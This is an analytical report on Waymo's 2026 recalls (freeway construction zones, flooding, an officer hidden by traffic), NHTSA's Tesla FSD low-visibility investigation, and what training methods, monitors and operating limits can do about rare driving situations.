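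The proportions depend entirely on the assumed frequency of unlisted cases, which is the hardest number to measure. To show that the failure rate is below 1% in each of the 100 listed cases, the developer would need about 300 independent trials of each without a failure. That is 30,000 trials in total, or 20 times the size of Waymo's test set.

Finding the unlisted cases one by one may also bring little benefit. In this example, a fleet would have to drive about 1.5 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering at least one unlisted case. If there are 2,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles, fixing one prevents only 0.0005 failures per million miles. A method that lowered the failure rate across all unlisted cases from 50% to 40% would prevent 0.2 failures per million miles, as much as fixing 400 kinds individually.

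## Rare situations on public roads: recalls and investigations in 2026

Waymo's robotaxis may not use a pure end-to-end controller. In 2018 the company's regular planner combined machine learning with explicit reasoning, and its 2026 recall reports on freeway construction and flooding contain nothing about the data that trained the current software. The recalls therefore can't show whether augmentation or auxiliary tasks caused a failure or could have prevented one. But both situations still cause trouble for a large fleet, even though Waymo has its own generative simulator and collection of rare scenes.

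In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For a robotaxi, a recall can mean new software or a limit on where the cars drive. The number of vehicles in a Waymo recall reflects how many cars run the affected software, not how many made the mistake. Waymo writes the reports itself, and in those on freeway construction and flooding, the field for the cause of the defect is empty.

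### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times in April and May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. Six of these entries happened in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

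Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still working on the remedy when The Straits Times published *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), from the car news site AutoSpies, gives the fullest account of the filing. It puts the recall at 4,488 vehicles and lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them. Without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, we can't tell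 from the counts of 13 and 11 whether the June update made such entries rarer.

Construction zones are a known type of edge case. They are one of the 11 categories in Waymo's public dataset of rare scenes, and NoRD's second-best category on that test. But a single category can contain a huge number of variants. Ten cone spacings, ten positions for the first cone, five kinds of barrier, four lane layouts and five lighting conditions make 10,000 combinations, even without workers or vehicles. A generator could produce many of these, but thousands of examples of ramp closure signs, the problem in Phoenix, might not teach a controller to stay out of a gap between cones.

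The correct action is also harder to determine when there is other traffic. On an otherwise empty road, a pseudo-expert only has to stay out of the closed lane. If a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, the closed lane may look like the safest way around it, and the pseudo-expert has to weigh the visible hazard against the risk of hitting workers who may be further down the road. Waymo's remark about priorities suggests that its software got a similar trade-off wrong.

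An auxiliary task could help a network recognise cones and signs, but the tarmac looks the same in closed and open lanes. TransFuser's map task, for example, would label both as road. A more useful task would be to predict whether each lane is open, which depends on how the cones, signs and barriers relate to one another.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away but injured nobody. The resulting recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

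The car had already detected the hazard, so better recognition of water would not have been enough. PlanT 2.0's failures at simulated roadblocks were similar. An auxiliary task that labels standing water might leave the decision unchanged. Depth prediction wouldn't show how deep the water is, because it estimates the distance to the water's surface, not to the road underneath.

Augmentation could add more floods to the training data, but each added example must be paired with the right action. People often slow down for shallow puddles and then drive through them, so ordinary recordings probably contain many examples of this and very few of a driver stopping at a flood. A controller that imitates these recordings could learn that slowing down is the normal response to water. Waymo has not reported this problem in its software, but it is a risk for any controller trained by imitation.

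The two possible mistakes also have very different costs. Let p be the probability that the water is impassable, C_flood the cost of driving into it if it is, and C_stop the cost of stopping for water that the car could have crossed. Stopping is the better choice when

p × C_flood > (1 − p) × C_stop

If losing control in a flood is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever p, the probability of losing control if it drives on, is above about 0.1%. An ordinary imitation loss doesn't reflect this difference in severity. Rewards or penalties can, but someone has to decide how large to make them.

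### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo's other November recall concerns junctions where people direct traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, a crash on 8 May led to the recall. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished installing a software update on 6 November, almost six months after the crash.

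A crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) probably concerns the same event, although the copy omits the day in May. Police officers were directing traffic at a junction in Austin, Texas. The Waymo car stopped, waited for cross traffic to clear, and entered the junction. An officer had directed another car to enter, and the two collided while the Waymo car was slowing to yield. The recorded speed was 8 miles per hour, and nobody reported an injury.

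That report does not mention that the car had lost sight of an officer. If it describes the same crash, a developer who built a synthetic scene from its text alone would probably recreate an ordinary failure to yield and omit this most important detail.

To avoid this crash, a controller has to remember an officer's instruction after the officer disappears from view. If it receives only the last two seconds of images, training can't teach it to react to an officer who disappeared five seconds ago. Augmentation would therefore need sequences in which an officer signals, a vehicle blocks the view, and the car keeps waiting. Even single clear images of an officer directing traffic are rare in driving data, and OpenLongTail's Waymo clips contained none.

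A pseudo-expert with perfect information could make the problem worse. Its data includes the officer behind the lorry, so it waits. In another recording, the same junction has no officer and the pseudo-expert drives on. A controller without memory receives nearly identical images with opposite labels, and may learn to creep forward as a compromise.

Semantic segmentation can't fill the gap, because no pixel in the current image belongs to the hidden officer. A better auxiliary task would be to predict which instruction is in force, even while the officer is out of view. This would reward internal features that preserve the instruction over time. But a longer history also gives the network more opportunities to find shortcuts, as happened with the car's past motion in ChauffeurNet.

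Police can override the usual rules on freeways too. On 6 November, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in a traffic break, officers zigzag slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them. The first time he encountered one, he had never heard of the practice, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. A controller could do the same without having seen a traffic break in training if it had learned more generally that a police car's movements can be instructions.

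### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Among these cases, NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) involves the system closest to a camera-based end-to-end controller. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies mainly on cameras and that a person has to supervise. When the cameras can no longer see well enough, a separate function, degradation detection, should recognise the problem and alert the driver.

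In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation, to find out whether these alerts come early enough. NHTSA found that in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, had not warned the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. These conditions included glare and airborne obscurants such as dust.

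The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Tesla updated the detection function after that death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes and might not have prevented them. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine. These figures don't give a crash rate because they don't include the distance driven in poor visibility. They also don't show how often people crash in the same conditions.

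The investigation was still open on 2 July, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more evidence in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). According to Playtech's Romanian-language article *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, the request has 24 sections and a deadline of 12 August. One section concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The document's contents are not public, and its title alone is poor evidence that Tesla regretted removing radar from its cars. The investigation is an engineering analysis, which may or may not lead to a recall.

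Synthetic fog and glare are easy to add to a recorded image, yet they can make the recorded action wrong. In uniform fog, the share of an object's contrast that reaches the camera falls with its distance d:

contrast = e^(−βd)

β measures the fog's density. With β = 0.03 per metre, a car 30 metres ahead keeps about 41% of its contrast, and one 100 metres ahead keeps only 5%. At 30 metres per second, a car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 105 metres to stop. A speed that was right in the original clear-weather recording would therefore be too fast in the foggy copy. A developer who adds the fog has to lower the target speed as well, or the controller will learn to drive fast in poor visibility.

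An auxiliary task could estimate visibility, and synthetic images would supply its labels without manual annotation, because the developer chooses β. But the task could not recover a vehicle that does not appear in the image at all. In several further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. When its view is poor, a controller has to slow down for that reason alone, without waiting to detect an obstacle.

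### Detecting trouble and handing over

Degradation detection is one version of a more general proposal to monitor the controller while it drives and hand over to something else when its output becomes unreliable. With FSD, the driver takes over. Waymo's cars have no driver, so the June remedy combined a detector for possible construction zones with lower speed and more help from remote staff. This design is sensible because the car can react before the system has confirmed that it has entered a construction zone.

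FSD's monitor often warned too late or not at all in the crashes under investigation. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes at least 11 more times after the June update, though nobody has published how often the new safeguards worked. A fair evaluation would need to count successful handovers and false alarms as well as failures.

False alarms are a particular problem because dangerous scenes are so rare. Suppose one mile in 10,000 contains a scene the controller can't handle, and a monitor detects 95% of these scenes but raises a false alarm in 0.1% of ordinary miles. Over 10,000 miles, it will raise about ten false alarms and one correct one. Stopping the car at every alarm may create new hazards on a freeway, while a driver who only gets warnings may learn to ignore them. Playtech reports that NHTSA also asked Tesla why it had changed its "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed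 the sound.

The handover also takes time. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 60 metres while a driver takes two seconds to look up and respond. Remote staff also need time to understand the scene, so the car must be able to slow down or stop safely by itself before they respond.

A monitor for unfamiliar scenes would not catch every case in these recalls. The flooded road had already triggered a response, but it was too weak. At the junction, the current image may have looked ordinary once traffic had hidden the officer. A monitor that only compared each image with the training data could have missed the danger, which came from the car losing track of the officer.

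### Limits on where the cars drive

If the software can't handle a situation reliably, the operator can try to keep the cars away from it. Such an operating limit reduces how often the cars encounter the situation, so it can work even when nobody knows how to fix the software. Better training instead lowers the chance of failing when the situation occurs.

On the day of the April incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with an elevated risk of flooding. These restrictions were an interim remedy, and the company was still developing a permanent one in May. They may not have been strict enough, because Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas that month over robotaxis entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

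On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed a much broader limit, barring Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* describes the two incidents the DMV cited. Three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, and the attempt to pass the traffic break came a day later. The DMV called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". It also noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo took corrective action.

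To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show the department that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The company also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets, but kept serving surface streets and testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The ban covers far more than construction zones, which makes it restrictive for Waymo but much easier to apply correctly than a list of closed ramps.

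Narrower limits depend on knowing where and when a problem will occur. Forecasters can warn of a flood, and road authorities can announce planned construction, but nobody can map an improvised traffic break or an officer at a broken traffic light in advance. A developer has to make the software handle these cases or accept restrictions on a whole class of roads.

Software updates don't always fix the problem either. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because its robotaxis had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. A stopped school bus is familiar and clearly marked, so it is much easier to reproduce in training than an officer hidden behind a lorry.

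### Waymo's crash record

These failures come from a fleet that, by Waymo's own account, crashes much less often than human drivers do. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives the company's figures as 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. They cover its "rider-only" miles, which the cars drive without a human specialist behind the wheel. A percentage of this kind comes from comparing two rates:

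reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per mile / human crashes per mile)

A 95% reduction means Waymo has one serious crash in the distance over which human drivers would have 20. The reduction depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. Drivers on city streets crash at different rates from those on rural freeways, and people may not report minor crashes that Waymo has to report. Waymo describes its human benchmarks as statistically comparable, but Potter does not explain how the company calculated them, so readers have reason to treat the exact percentages with some caution.

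The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), supports part of the claim. It found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. The number of crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the fleet also grew. For example, if the distance driven grows fourfold while crashes triple, the rate falls by a quarter. A falling rate doesn't by itself show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

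Raw crash counts are even less informative. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes California had recorded for 2026 by 19 November. Waymo runs by far the largest robotaxi service, so it would have most of the crashes even if its cars were safer than everyone else's. The count also includes crashes that other drivers caused.

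A good crash record is compatible with the DMV's concern about construction zones, because Waymo's overall figures include many miles on surface streets and an entry into a closed lane counts as a crash only if the car hits something. None of the 11 entries between 1 October and 9 November caused a collision, but 11 is too few to show that such entries are safe. Even if the 11 were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision would be about 24% per entry.
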